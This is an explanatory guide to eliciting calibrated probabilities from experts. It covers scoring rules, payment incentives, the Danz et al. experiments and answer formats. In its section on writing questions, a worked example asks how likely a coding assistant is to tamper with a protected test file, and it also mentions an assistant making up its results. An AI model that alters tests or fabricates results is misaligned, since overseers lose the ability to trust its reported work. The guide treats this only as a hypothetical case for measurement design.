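# Eliciting calibrated probabilities from experts and converting confidence ratings into probabilities

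## What a probability judgement is and how it is scored

Expert elicitation means asking people who know a subject how probable something is, in a form that others can check and use in calculations. Weather services adopted it early, doctors and engineers use it, and researchers who evaluate AI systems now depend on it. People in these fields may need to know how likely a diagnosis is, what a model will do next, or how likely some harm is.

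### What 80% means

A radiologist reads a chest X-ray and sets a slider to 80% for pneumonia. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists judged past cases in much this way, with and without help from an AI system. The number a radiologist enters is her report, which may differ from her belief, for instance because she is in a hurry or would rather be blamed for a false alarm than for a miss.

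When a radiologist says that a patient has an 80% chance of having pneumonia, she means that about 80 in 100 of the X-rays for which she says 80% should come from patients with pneumonia. This patient either has pneumonia or does not, so one case cannot prove the 80% right or wrong. Agarwal and colleagues included a true-or-false question about what an 80% prediction means in the quiz that every participant had to pass before starting.

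A percentage sign alone does not guarantee this reading. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, next to an AI tool that displayed its "confidence" in each one. They warned the participants that this confidence might not be a frequency, and the warning was apt. The tool flagged a finding once its confidence reached 60%, yet only 52% of the flagged findings were really there. (The researchers had picked hard images on purpose, which may account for some of the gap.)

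A confidence rating, such as 4 out of 5 or "likely", is even vaguer. It has no fixed meaning as a probability, so nobody can compare it with an observed rate until someone has fitted a conversion to data. Agarwal and colleagues printed six verbal labels along their slider, with "likely" covering 70% to 90%. Few people would guess from the words alone that "highly unlikely" (below 10%) was lower than "very unlikely" (10% to 30%).

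A probability is also different from a decision, and both studies asked for the two separately. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, a radiologist recommends treatment or follow-up when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, or p/(1 − p), so a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is odds of 1 to 4, or 20%, so a 25% chance of pneumonia is enough to act on. Someone who saw only the recommendation could not tell whether the radiologist's probability was 25% or 95%. For the two broad groups of chest conditions at the centre of the study, the median ratio that the researchers inferred from the radiologists' answers was 0.489, which means acting when the probability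 is above roughly 33%.

### "My answer is right" and "the disease is present"

In many studies of confidence, people choose an answer and then judge the probability that it is correct. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, a study for the US Office of Naval Research, begins with the example of asking whether the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal is longer, and how probable it is that the chosen answer is correct. With two options, this probability runs only from 50% to 100%, since anyone who thought the other answer more likely would choose it instead. The probability that a disease is present, by contrast, runs from 0% to 100%. A radiologist who answers "no pneumonia" and is 80% sure has given pneumonia a probability of 20%, so an analyst who records 80% as the probability of pneumonia has reversed the judgement.

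A person can also be well calibrated about whether her answers are right but poorly calibrated about how likely the event is. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 X-rays and is 80% sure of each answer. She answers "disease present" for 50 of them and is right 30 times; she answers "disease absent" for the other 50 and is right every time. She is right 80 times in 100, which matches her stated confidence. But her probabilities of disease are 20 percentage points too high in both groups. She gave 80% where 60% of patients had the disease, and in effect 20% where none did. Scoring only her confidence in her answers would miss this error. Researchers therefore have to choose which question to ask before anyone answers, and keep to it in the analysis.

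### Calibration and discrimination

An expert is calibrated when her stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% probability occur. The most common calibration error is overconfidence, which means giving probabilities that are too extreme. For example, when an overconfident expert is 80% confident in her answers, fewer than 80% of them are right.

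An expert can also lean towards one outcome, as the radiologist with her hundred X-rays does. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, gives a real example from 85 US Weather Bureau forecasts of rain. It rained half the time when the forecast probability was 80% or more, and 29% of the time when it was between 40% and 59%. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale.

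Discrimination is how well the reports separate cases that turn out true from those that turn out false. It is distinct from calibration. For example, a doctor who says 60% for every patient with pneumonia and 40% for every patient without it discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

The opposite failure, being calibrated but uninformative, is easier to overlook. In the dog study, only 91 of 1,320 possible findings were present, a base rate of about 7%. Somebody who entered 7% every time without looking at an X-ray would be calibrated, because about 7% of the findings were present. But their judgements would be useless, because healthy and sick dogs would get the same number. Accuracy doesn't reveal this problem either. Answering "absent" every time would be right for 93% of the findings, whereas the radiologists, using the AI tool, were right for 90% to 91%.

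All of these comparisons need a target to score the probabilities against. Many chest conditions have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues averaged the probabilities of five chest specialists and counted a condition as present when the average exceeded 50%. Fogliato and colleagues counted a finding as present when at least half of 10 to 13 radiologists had identified it. In such studies, a "calibrated" radiologist's probabilities match how often the panel counts a condition or finding as present, which is probably close to how often it is actually present but not the same.

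### The Brier score and log loss

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. Write p for the reported probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score of one report is

(p − y)²

and the score of a series is the mean. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Brier's own formula adds up the squared distances for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are exactly twice as large. Readers have to check which version a paper uses, and which direction. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards, where higher is better.

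Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the expert gave to what happened. It equals −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. Again, lower is better.

What recommends both rules is that they are proper: an expert gets the best expected score by reporting her true belief. Brier had seen forecasters "hedging" or "playing the system", studying the verification formula when they should have been studying the weather, and wanted a score that gave them no reason to. For his score the proof takes a few lines. Suppose the expert believes that the event has probability q, and reports p. She expects to score (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so her expected score is

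q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She cannot influence the last term, q(1 − q), because it does not contain p. The term (p − q)² is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so q is her only best report and the rule is strictly proper. (A rule that gave everybody the same score would be proper only in the weaker sense that an honest report scores no worse than any other, and it would be useless.) Log loss is also strictly proper, because its expected value, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), has its only minimum at p = q.

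The proof assumes that the expert cares only about her score, which matters when organisers consider paying experts by scoring rule. The proof also shows that the incentive to report accurately is weak near the true probability. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, points out that a report ten percentage points off worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.01, whatever the true probability.

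### Ten forecasts at 80%

Suppose an expert assigns 80% to each of ten answers, and seven are right. Each success has a Brier score of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each failure (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the mean is (0.28 + 1.92)/10 = 0.22. Under log loss, each success scores −ln 0.8 = 0.223 and each failure −ln 0.2 = 1.609, for a mean of 0.639. The table below shows how other reports on the same ten questions would have scored. Its last column gives the mean absolute error, which is the average absolute difference between report and outcome.

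| Report, ten times | Mean Brier score | Mean log loss | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.639 | 0.38 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Both proper rules rank 70% best, as they should. The expert's overconfidence worsened her Brier score by 0.01, the square of her ten-point error. Reporting 100% would have scored worse than reporting 50%. Absolute error, however, keeps improving as the report moves towards 100%, so an expert who wanted to score well on it would exaggerate. Agarwal and colleagues use absolute error as their main measure of diagnostic quality, but the bonus they offered to some of the radiologists depended on squared error, which gave those participants no reason to exaggerate.

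An expert whose 80% forecasts are perfectly calibrated will still get seven or fewer out of ten right about one time in three, so one such run is too little evidence to call the expert overconfident.

The infinite entry in the table comes from the three failures. An expert who says 100% has given the alternative 0%, and −ln 0 is infinite. The total log loss is minus the logarithm of the product of the probabilities that the expert gave to everything that happened, so a single zero makes the total infinite, however good the other forecasts are. This is partly reasonable, because an expert who says 0% has called the event impossible. A report of 1% would have added a large but finite loss of 4.6, while the Brier score never adds more than 1 for any mistake. In practice many zeros are careless. No one computed log loss for the dog study, but its sliders started at 0%, so a radiologist who skipped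 a finding that was present would have had an infinite loss for the entire session.

### Reading a score

A Brier score means little without knowing how hard the questions were. The natural baseline is a forecaster who always states the base rate. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting which questions a language model will get right, gives this forecaster's score as q(1 − q), where q is the base rate. That is 0.25 at a base rate of 50% and about 0.064 in the dog study, a good score that requires no skill. Scores are comparable only when the experts answered the same questions. In Hoessly's simulations, predictions that overstated the risks by ten points had a median score of 0.064 in one population, while predictions that matched the true risks exactly scored 0.167 in another, where the true risks were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

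Sources disagree about what a perfect score is because they use the word "perfect" differently. *PredictaBoard* gives the perfect assessor a score of 0, as Brier did. Hoessly calls that a misconception, because someone who knows that a risk is exactly 10% still expects to score 0.09. A score of 0 requires foreseeing every outcome, and very few experts face questions where that is possible.

*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) splits the mean score into miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, where uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always gives the base rate. For the ten forecasts at 80%, miscalibration is 0.01, discrimination is zero because the expert gave the same probability every time, and uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the mean score is 0.01 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.22.

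Brier's worked example fits these figures. It rained on three of ten forecast occasions, so "no rain" was right seven times. On the 0-to-1 scale, a constant 80% for no rain would have scored 0.22 and a constant 70% would have scored 0.21. The actual forecaster, who gave different probabilities on different occasions, scored about 0.095. Nearly all of the possible improvement depended on telling rainy occasions from dry ones, since correcting the constant from 80% to 70% would have lowered the score by only 0.01.

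Looking at calibration alone can therefore badly mislead a researcher. Resin re-examined a method that recalibrates image classifiers by replacing each predicted probability with the frequency observed among similar predictions. On images in 100 classes, the version previously praised for its low calibration error cut miscalibration by more than 90%, but it also removed most of the classifier's discrimination. The share of images classified correctly fell from 77.5% to 48.3%, and the Brier score more than doubled.

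### The order of work

To get probabilities from experts, a study's organisers first write questions that someone can later settle, specify the target, and choose and train the experts. They then collect the reports and convert any that are not yet probabilities, such as ratings from 1 to 5 or sets of scores that do not add up to 1. Next, they test the probabilities against known answers, combine those of several experts, and use the result, for example to judge whether an AI system's explanation helped people predict what the system would do. Conversion has to come before testing and combining because a "4" does not correspond to a particular frequency, and averaging one expert's "4" with another's "likely" does not produce a probability.

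## Preparing the questions, the experts and the payment

### Writing a question that someone can settle

Scoring a probability requires knowing whether the event happened, so the question must specify in advance what counts as the event, when it must happen, which source will settle it and under what conditions. A simple test is to give two people the draft question and a few invented outcomes, and ask each person separately whether the event happened in each case. If their answers differ, the experts will probably interpret the question differently too, and some of the disagreement between their probabilities will come from the wording.

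Suppose that a company asks a panel, "Is our new coding assistant likely to cheat?" One expert might count any shortcut as cheating, and another only deliberate deception. One might think of a single task, and another of a whole year of use, during which some cheating is almost certain. A usable version would be:

> On 3 March 2027, the test team will draw one task at random from its list of 200 programming tasks and run version 2.1 of the assistant on it once, with default settings and no internet access. What is the probability that the assistant will change or delete a test file that it was instructed to leave alone? The team will use the log of file changes to determine the answer. If the run crashes before the assistant submits its work, the team will draw another task.

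The event can now be checked in a log, so nobody has to judge the assistant's intentions, and the experts know in advance how a crash would be counted. However, the question is also narrower, so an assistant that made up its results without touching the test files would count as not having cheated. Organisers who also care about made-up results should write a separate question, because adding "or cheats in some other way" would make this one ambiguous again.

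The new version also asks about one run, drawn at random, rather than the share of the 200 tasks on which the assistant will tamper with a file. Healy, in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, a guide for experimental economists, prefers this form because the answer is a single number. A belief about a share is a whole distribution, so organisers have to specify whether they want its mean, its median or its most likely value. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, lean towards asking for a frequency and a range around it where experts can think of the probability as a frequency. This takes more work, but it distinguishes an expert who is sure that the assistant tampers on 10% of tasks from one who thinks that 0% and 20% are equally likely. Both would say 10% for a single run. In research that Healy cites, people's answers to the two forms did not fit together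 as probability theory requires, so organisers should choose one form and keep to it.

Some questions only make sense under a condition, such as the company releasing the assistant by June. Such a question should state that the organisers will discard the answers if there is no release. Otherwise, experts who expect "no release" to count as "no cheating" will give lower probabilities of cheating than the rest.

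Hanea and colleagues reviewed the evidence behind three established procedures for expert elicitation, and much of what follows on experts and training comes from their review. They recommend that the team include someone who knows the subject and helps write the questions but does not answer them. The experts can talk before they answer, but only to clear up misunderstandings, and should then give their first estimates privately. According to one guide they cite, about 20 questions a day is a reasonable load. Others have asked many more, and Hanea and colleagues know of no study that measured how longer sessions affect the answers.

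### Choosing the experts

A good expert knows the subject and can express that knowledge as a probability. Organisers can easily check subject knowledge from a CV, but a CV is a poor guide to how well someone expresses it as a probability. In the research that Hanea and colleagues review, neither credentials nor peer recommendations correlated with the quality of people's judgements about uncertain facts. Selecting by reputation can also exclude knowledgeable people whom nobody thought to recommend. Organisers can test candidates more directly with seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know.

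The experts still need subject knowledge. Someone who is good with probabilities but has never read an assistant's logs has little to go on beyond the base rate. For the coding question, a sensible panel might include engineers who have used similar assistants, testers who have caught them tampering, and one or two people with a good forecasting record. Hanea and colleagues advise recruiting people who differ in specialism, experience, age and gender, in the hope that they will also think differently, but admit that nobody knows how much diversity is enough.

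There is better evidence on how many experts to use, mostly from simulations and experiments that average the experts' answers with equal weights. With fewer than five experts, one eccentric answer can shift the average a lot. Each expert beyond the twelfth adds very little. The current advice for all three procedures is to use four to ten experts and to recruit a few more in case some drop out.

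A proper score offers little protection against conflicts of interest, because its penalty for small distortions is so light. Suppose a developer on the panel loses $100 for each full point of Brier score. Shading her answer by ten percentage points would cost her $1 on average, far less than a delayed product launch could.

An expert may also be able to change the outcome. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014), a survey of ways to pay for beliefs, assumes in its mathematics that the outcome does not depend on the expert's report. A developer who has answered 2% and can still patch the assistant before the test can break that assumption. It seems best to let such people brief the panel but not answer, or at least to record their interests and check whether the result changes without their answers. The people who run the session and analyse the answers should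 preferably have no stake in the decision either.

### Training

Guidelines for expert elicitation usually recommend training, in which experts learn how the procedure works, answer practice questions in the same format as the real ones, and then see the correct answers and their scores. Some organisers use questions about sport or the weather so that experts concentrate on judging uncertainty rather than argue about their own field. Others prefer questions from the experts' field because professionals find them more engaging. Hanea and colleagues know of no formal study that compares the two, and suggest using both.

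There is little evidence that training experts improves their answers. People have credited training with calming experts' nerves, motivating them and revealing their biases, but Hanea and colleagues say these claims come from good practice, not formal studies. Apart from some studies of undergraduates, they found no evidence that training with feedback works in structured elicitation, and they list as an open question whether "de-biasing" works at all.

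Organisers can still use training to find out who has misunderstood the task. Agarwal and colleagues did this with a quiz for radiologists that included a question on what an 80% prediction means. A short practice round is much less useful for diagnosing overconfidence, because bad luck can easily make a calibrated expert look overconfident. Telling her to be less confident would then make her calibration worse.

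### Paying by the quadratic rule

Economists often pay people according to how accurate their probabilities turn out to be, in the hope that they will take the task seriously and answer honestly. The best-known method, the quadratic scoring rule, turns the Brier score into money. If the most that an expert can earn is $8, she receives

$8 × [1 − (p − y)²],

with p for her report and y for the outcome, as before.

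An expert paid by the Brier score earns the most on average by reporting the probability she believes, because the score is proper. For example, if she believes that an event has an 80% chance and says so, she gets $7.68 if it happens and $2.88 if it does not, an average of $6.72. If she says 70%, she gets $7.28 or $4.08, an average of $6.64. Log loss is harder to turn into money because it has no upper limit. Organisers have to cap it, and Schlag and colleagues point out that the capped rule is no longer strictly proper.

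But not everyone wants the highest average payment. If an expert believes 80% but says 70%, she gives up 40 cents in the likely case and gains $1.20 in the unlikely one, and a risk-averse person may well prefer that. Suppose the value she places on her winnings grows with their square root, so that four times the money is worth only twice as much to her. Her best report is then about 74%. An organiser who sees the 74% cannot tell how far risk aversion has moved it from what she believes.

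One remedy is to keep the payments very small, since people are less cautious about small sums. Another is to measure each person's attitude to risk separately and correct their answers for it. A third, now standard in economics, is to reward people with something other than money.

### The binarized scoring rule

Under the binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui published in 2013, the expert earns a chance of winning a fixed prize. She reports a probability p. When the outcome is known, the organisers give her a lottery ticket that wins the prize with probability 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For someone who believes the event has an 80% chance, the possible reports compare as follows.

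| Report | Chance of the prize if the event happens | Chance if it does not | Overall chance at a belief of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Her attitude to risk drops out because she can only end up with $8 or with nothing. Write u(8) and u(0) for the value that she places on each, and w for her overall chance of winning. Her expected value is

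w × u(8) + (1 − w) × u(0) = u(0) + w × [u(8) − u(0)].

As long as she prefers $8 to nothing, this is largest when w is largest, whether she avoids risk or seeks it. Because w is 1 minus her expected Brier score, it is largest when she reports what she believes.

Organisers can run the rule without showing anyone a formula. A computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 100. If the event happens, the expert wins when her report is above the smaller number. If the event does not happen, she wins when her report is below the larger one. If she reports 80% and the event happens, she loses only if both numbers are above 80. The probability of that is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so her chance of winning is 96%, as shown in the table.

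The rule still assumes that people combine their own uncertainty about the event with the known odds of the ticket, as the last column of the table does. Healy notes in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides, that experiments have mostly found that people do not do this, although the evidence from scoring rules themselves had looked better. Someone who looks only at the middle columns will see that reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the chance of winning by five points if she is right and raises it by fifteen if she is wrong. The temptation to report a lower probability is stronger near certainty. A person who believes 99% and reports 89% raises her chance of winning from 2% to 21% if she is wrong, and lowers it only from 99.99% to 98.79% if she is right.

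### What happened when people saw the incentives

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people answer honestly under the binarized rule. Because they couldn't observe people's true beliefs, they used a question with a known answer. Undergraduates in a Pittsburgh laboratory saw a red urn and a blue urn, and were told the chance that a random draw would select the red one, for example 30%. In each of ten rounds, they first reported the probability of red, so the right answer was the number they had just read. They then saw balls from the selected urn and revised their answer twice. The researchers paid for one answer in each of two rounds, with a prize of $8.

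The researchers told every participant that the most accurate guess would give the best chance of winning. The groups, of about 60 people each, differed only in what else they learned about the payment. One group saw the exact chances of winning on the screen as they moved the slider. Another saw the same chances and had a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning for any belief and report. A third read a short description of the draw with two random numbers, and a fourth got no details. The table gives the percentage of first answers that were "false reports", the researchers' term for answers that differed from the stated probability.

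| What participants learned about the payment | All questions | Stated probability of 50% | Stated probability of 20%, 30%, 70% or 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| Exact chances and a calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| Description in words | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| No details | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

Participants who saw their exact chances of winning gave false reports nearly twice as often as those who got no details, and the increase came almost entirely from questions where the right answer was not 50%. On those questions, 28.3% of the first group's answers lay between the right answer and 50%, compared with 5.8% of the second group's. Some participants had plainly worked out that 50% was the safe option. One wrote that they stayed at 50% because it gave a 75% chance of winning the $8 whichever urn came up.

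Other results from the study suggest that confusion about the question did not cause the false reports. One group started without details of the incentives but saw after each round what chance of winning their answers had given them. Their false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. The researchers also asked 162 people to choose between pairs of lottery tickets, without mentioning beliefs, and told them how likely each ticket was to count. Most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning, and the most common mistake was to pick a pair whose two chances were closer together. Risk aversion does not seem to explain the results either, because participants' attitudes to risk did not predict who distorted their answers. False reports also rose under the quadratic rule, from 25.6% to 39.2% when participants in an online version saw the incentives.

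Distortion of this kind can change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on competitiveness in which people in groups of four add numbers, and asked each person how likely they were to have come first. When people did not see the payoffs, men gave a probability about 15 points higher than women who had performed equally well. The gap was only 4 points, and no longer statistically significant, among people who saw them. If answers drift towards the middle, the differences between them shrink, so a study of how far an explanation moved someone's probability could underestimate the change.

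Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the drift towards the centre. That rules out some errors of analysis but adds no new participants. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a new experiment at a conference, with questions about the UK National Lottery, whose odds anyone can calculate. Only eight of the planned 140 people took part, so it cannot settle much. Better support for the finding comes from the original authors' own variations and from a later comparison with unpaid questions.

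### Paid methods against plain questions

*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared the binarized rule with simply asking people what they think and with the stochastic Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. In this mechanism, participants are paid through what is in effect a series of choices. For each percentage from 1 to 100, the participant chooses between a prize if the event happens and the same prize with that percentage chance. The computer then picks one of these choices at random and carries it out. Someone who believes 80% but reports 70% may get a 75% chance of the prize when she would rather have bet on the event. Healy favours this method on theoretical grounds, because people only have to recognise the better option in each choice and need not combine two kinds of uncertainty.

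Both paid methods took participants more time and effort than the plain question. The binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than the plain question, and the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism also reduced accuracy, though by less. People who were good with probabilities made smaller errors under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, but their skill did not help them under the binarized rule. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from the research centre that issued the paper, adds that people who found the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism hard often tried harder and did better as a result.

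In an earlier survey, *Experimental methods*, Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) similarly concluded that unpaid questions do about as well as complicated paid ones. In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) reviewed the experiments and went further, concluding that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest answers.

There is still a case for payment. Danz and colleagues (2022) cite several earlier experiments in which paid answers were better than unpaid ones, for example because they were closer to the outcome or more consistent with what the person later did. Without payment, people may not bother to think about a hard question and may enter a round number or leave the slider where it was. They may also give answers that make them look good or that justify something they have already done. Charness and colleagues take these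 problems seriously and suspect that simpler payment schemes are the solution. For example, organisers could ask in how many of ten runs the coding assistant will tamper with a file, and pay a fixed prize for the exact number. This is easy to understand, but it reveals only the number that the expert thinks most likely. Charness and colleagues found very few studies that compare such simple methods with unpaid questions, so their view remains a conjecture.

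### What carries over to experts

All of these experiments used students or online participants, and the clearest results come from questions whose answer was printed on the screen. An expert who reads an X-ray or a model's log has to work out the answer. Her reputation and interest in the subject may also give her reasons to be accurate that an online worker lacks. But she may have more reason to hedge if a confident mistake would embarrass her in front of colleagues.

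The warning against displaying payoffs probably carries over to experts. Safe reports look just as attractive to a radiologist as to a student, and the evidence suggests that ability does little to protect people. In the Pittsburgh experiment, a test of reflective thinking did not predict who distorted their answers after seeing the exact chances, and skill with probabilities did not help online participants under the binarized rule. Participants in Pittsburgh also drifted towards 50% on the harder questions, where they had to update their beliefs after seeing balls from the urn. On those questions, 11.6% of answers from people who saw the exact chances were exactly 50% when the correct answer was well away from it, compared with 2.9% of answers from people who got no details.

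The finding that unpaid questions do as well is less certain to apply to other tasks. Copying down a known probability takes little effort, so payment can do little to improve the answers. Payment might help more when an expert must spend twenty minutes on a case and would rather spend five, but none of the studies above tested this.

For most expert studies, a flat fee and a plain request for honest probabilities therefore seem a reasonable default. If the organisers also want to pay for accuracy, they can truthfully tell experts that an honest answer gives the best chance of the prize, describe the draw in a sentence or two, and show the payoff table only to those who ask. In the Pittsburgh group that got no details, one participant in 60 asked for them. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about this advice because they find it odd that an incentive should work best when people cannot see it.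 They suggest that researchers who need only a coarse answer ask for one, such as whether the probability is above 30%. This suits a study of a single decision with a known threshold, but the answers are not detailed enough to measure calibration.

If organisers ask for both a probability and a decision, as the radiology studies did, and pay for both, an expert can use one answer to offset a possible loss on the other, for instance by recommending treatment and then reporting a low probability of disease. Paying for only one answer, chosen at random, reduces this temptation but may not remove it. Under any payment scheme, a short pilot with questions whose odds everyone knows, such as a draw from an urn, can reveal problems. Experts who read that the chance is 20% and enter 35% either have misunderstood the task or are responding to the payment, and giving half of them a flat fee would help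 to distinguish these explanations.

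## Choosing how experts enter their answers

Once the questions are ready, the organisers must decide what the experts will see on the screen. This matters because people with the same belief may enter different answers depending on whether they drag a slider, type a number or build a whole distribution.

The right format depends on whether the question asks for a single probability, such as the chance that the coding assistant tampers with a file on one random task, or for the share of tasks on which it does so. A question about a share calls for a whole distribution.

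| Format | What the expert does | What the researcher receives |
|---|---|---|
| One slider | Sets a handle between 0% and 100% | One probability, usually in steps of 1% |
| Typed number | Types a percentage | One probability, as precise as the expert makes it |
| One slider per option | Sets a slider for each diagnosis, outcome or range of values | One score per option |
| Scale with words and numbers | Marks a point on a line that carries both | One probability, often a rough one |
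| Tokens in bins | Places, say, 100 tokens in columns that stand for ranges of values | A distribution that adds up to 100% |
| Drawn distribution | Draws a curve or adjusts a ready-made one | A distribution over many narrow ranges |
| Best estimate and interval | Gives the likeliest value and a range around it | Three numbers, to which the researcher fits a distribution |

Separate sliders often produce scores that do not add up to 100, a problem the next section discusses. *Format dependent probabilities* reports an eye-tracking experiment in which participants made this mistake more often on rating scales than when they came up with the numbers themselves.

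For a single probability, a slider and a typed number seem to work about equally well. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, compared visual scales with an open question and found that answers in both formats correlated with people's actual health and health behaviour. Where the formats differed, the visual scales did slightly better. People liked the straight-line scale best, whether or not they were good with numbers.

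### A thousand probabilities from two doctors

Some projects need so many probabilities that speed becomes the main concern. In the late 1990s, two cancer specialists in Amsterdam had to supply about a thousand for a computer model of cancer of the oesophagus. A typical question was how likely a tumour of a certain shape and length was to have grown to a certain depth. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1999) describes how the usual methods failed. A line marked only 0, 0.5 and 1 gave the doctors little guidance, and when they marked several probabilities on the same line, they tended to space the marks attractively. They could not picture 100 patients with a particular tumour, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. Comparing bets took too long, and some of the bets described unethical situations.

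The researchers then wrote each question in a sentence or two of plain text, beside its own vertical scale marked with both numbers and words. They had asked other people, some of them from medicine, to rank seven common expressions of probability and judge how far apart they were. From the answers, they calculated that "certain" meant 100%, "probable" about 85%, "expected" about 75%, "fifty-fifty" 50%, "uncertain" about 25%, "improbable" about 15% and "impossible" 0%. With this scale, the doctors supplied 150 to 200 probabilities an hour. They finished in two months, after more than a year of on-and-off attempts with other methods, but each two-hour interview took the researchers about ten hours to prepare.

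The doctors said that when they were unsure they thought in words, which then helped them find a place on the scale. But they also needed the numbers. Oncologists tell patients "improbable" rather than "impossible", so these two took "improbable" to mean 5% or less. On a scale with only words, the researchers would have recorded those answers as 15%.

This is good evidence that the scale is fast and comfortable, at least for two doctors who had already practised with other methods. It is much weaker evidence of accuracy. The finished model gave the highest probability to the recorded cancer stage in 94 of 155 patients (61%), but nobody built a second model from answers in another format for comparison.

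### Four ways to enter a distribution

The most direct comparison of formats for whole distributions comes from Crosetto and de Haan (2023), in *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*. They recruited 372 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each person one of four interfaces:

- Click-and-Drag, which the researchers designed themselves: participants click to create points and drag them around, and the software joins the points into a curve.
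- Sliders: one for each bin.
- Typed numbers: one for each bin.
- An adjustable curve: a ready-made bell shape with three handles that move, widen and skew it. The researchers modelled it on the forecasting website Metaculus, whose exact code they did not have.

Participants saw a picture of a distribution and had to copy it, so the right answer was known. Each person did this 24 times, across four shapes, three bin counts (7, 15 or 30) and two time limits (15 or 45 seconds). A perfect copy earned 20 cents. To measure accuracy, the researchers added up the absolute differences between copy and target over all the bins and subtracted the total from 100%. For a copy that adds up to 100%, an accuracy of 60% therefore means that a fifth of the probability was in the wrong bins.

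| | Click-and-Drag | Sliders | Typed numbers | Adjustable curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy overall | 60.6% | 49.1% | 42.8% | 47.4% |
| With 45 seconds | 65.7% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 48.8% |
| With 15 seconds | 55.4% | 38.5% | 33.4% | 46.0% |
| With 7 bins | 68.5% | 70.5% | 64.5% | 48.3% |
| With 15 bins | 61.6% | 52.3% | 43.3% | 46.5% |
| With 30 bins | 51.8% | 25.7% | 20.0% | 47.5% |
| "Hard to use" (1 to 7) | 3.77 | 3.95 | 4.16 | 4.51 |
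| "Frustrating" (1 to 7) | 3.59 | 3.74 | 4.24 | 4.28 |
| "Difficult to understand" (1 to 7) | 3.48 | 3.41 | 3.43 | 4.05 |
| Screens barely attempted, out of 24 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 11.4 |

Click-and-Drag was the most accurate overall and the fastest. Five seconds into the 15-second screens, its users had reached an accuracy of about 20%, while people using sliders or number boxes were at about 3%. Its advantage came mainly from the screens with many bins, since a curve takes no more work to draw over 30 bins than over seven. With seven bins, sliders did just as well on everything the experiment measured, so an expert who has to divide 100% among a handful of diagnoses can use them instead.

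Ease-of-use ratings differed less than accuracy did. Participants found Click-and-Drag less frustrating than typing and better than the adjustable curve on all three questions, but its other differences from the alternatives were not statistically significant. The last row of the table is harder to interpret because the adjustable curve started as a bell shape that already earned some money, so its users had less reason to adjust it. When the researchers left out everyone who had idled on more than three screens, Click-and-Drag still beat sliders and typing, but only two users of the adjustable curve remained.

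Copying a picture in 15 seconds is also very different from stating a belief about an AI system. The same participants answered one question that was more realistic, about the highest temperature in New York on a day two weeks ahead, with 31 bins. About 9% of the slider users and 7% of those who typed put all of their probability into a single bin, and nobody did so with either kind of curve. Most of the people who used a single bin were probably just saving themselves work, but an analyst who did not know this would conclude that they were extremely overconfident.

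### Tokens in bins

Tokens are the best-supported method for distributions with few bins, but Crosetto and de Haan did not test them. According to *A JavaScript library for adding distribution builders to your experiments*, from Decision Science News, the first known user of the method was a researcher named Kabus, who used poker chips in 1976. The JavaScript library lets researchers add a digital version, often called a Distribution Builder, to an online study.

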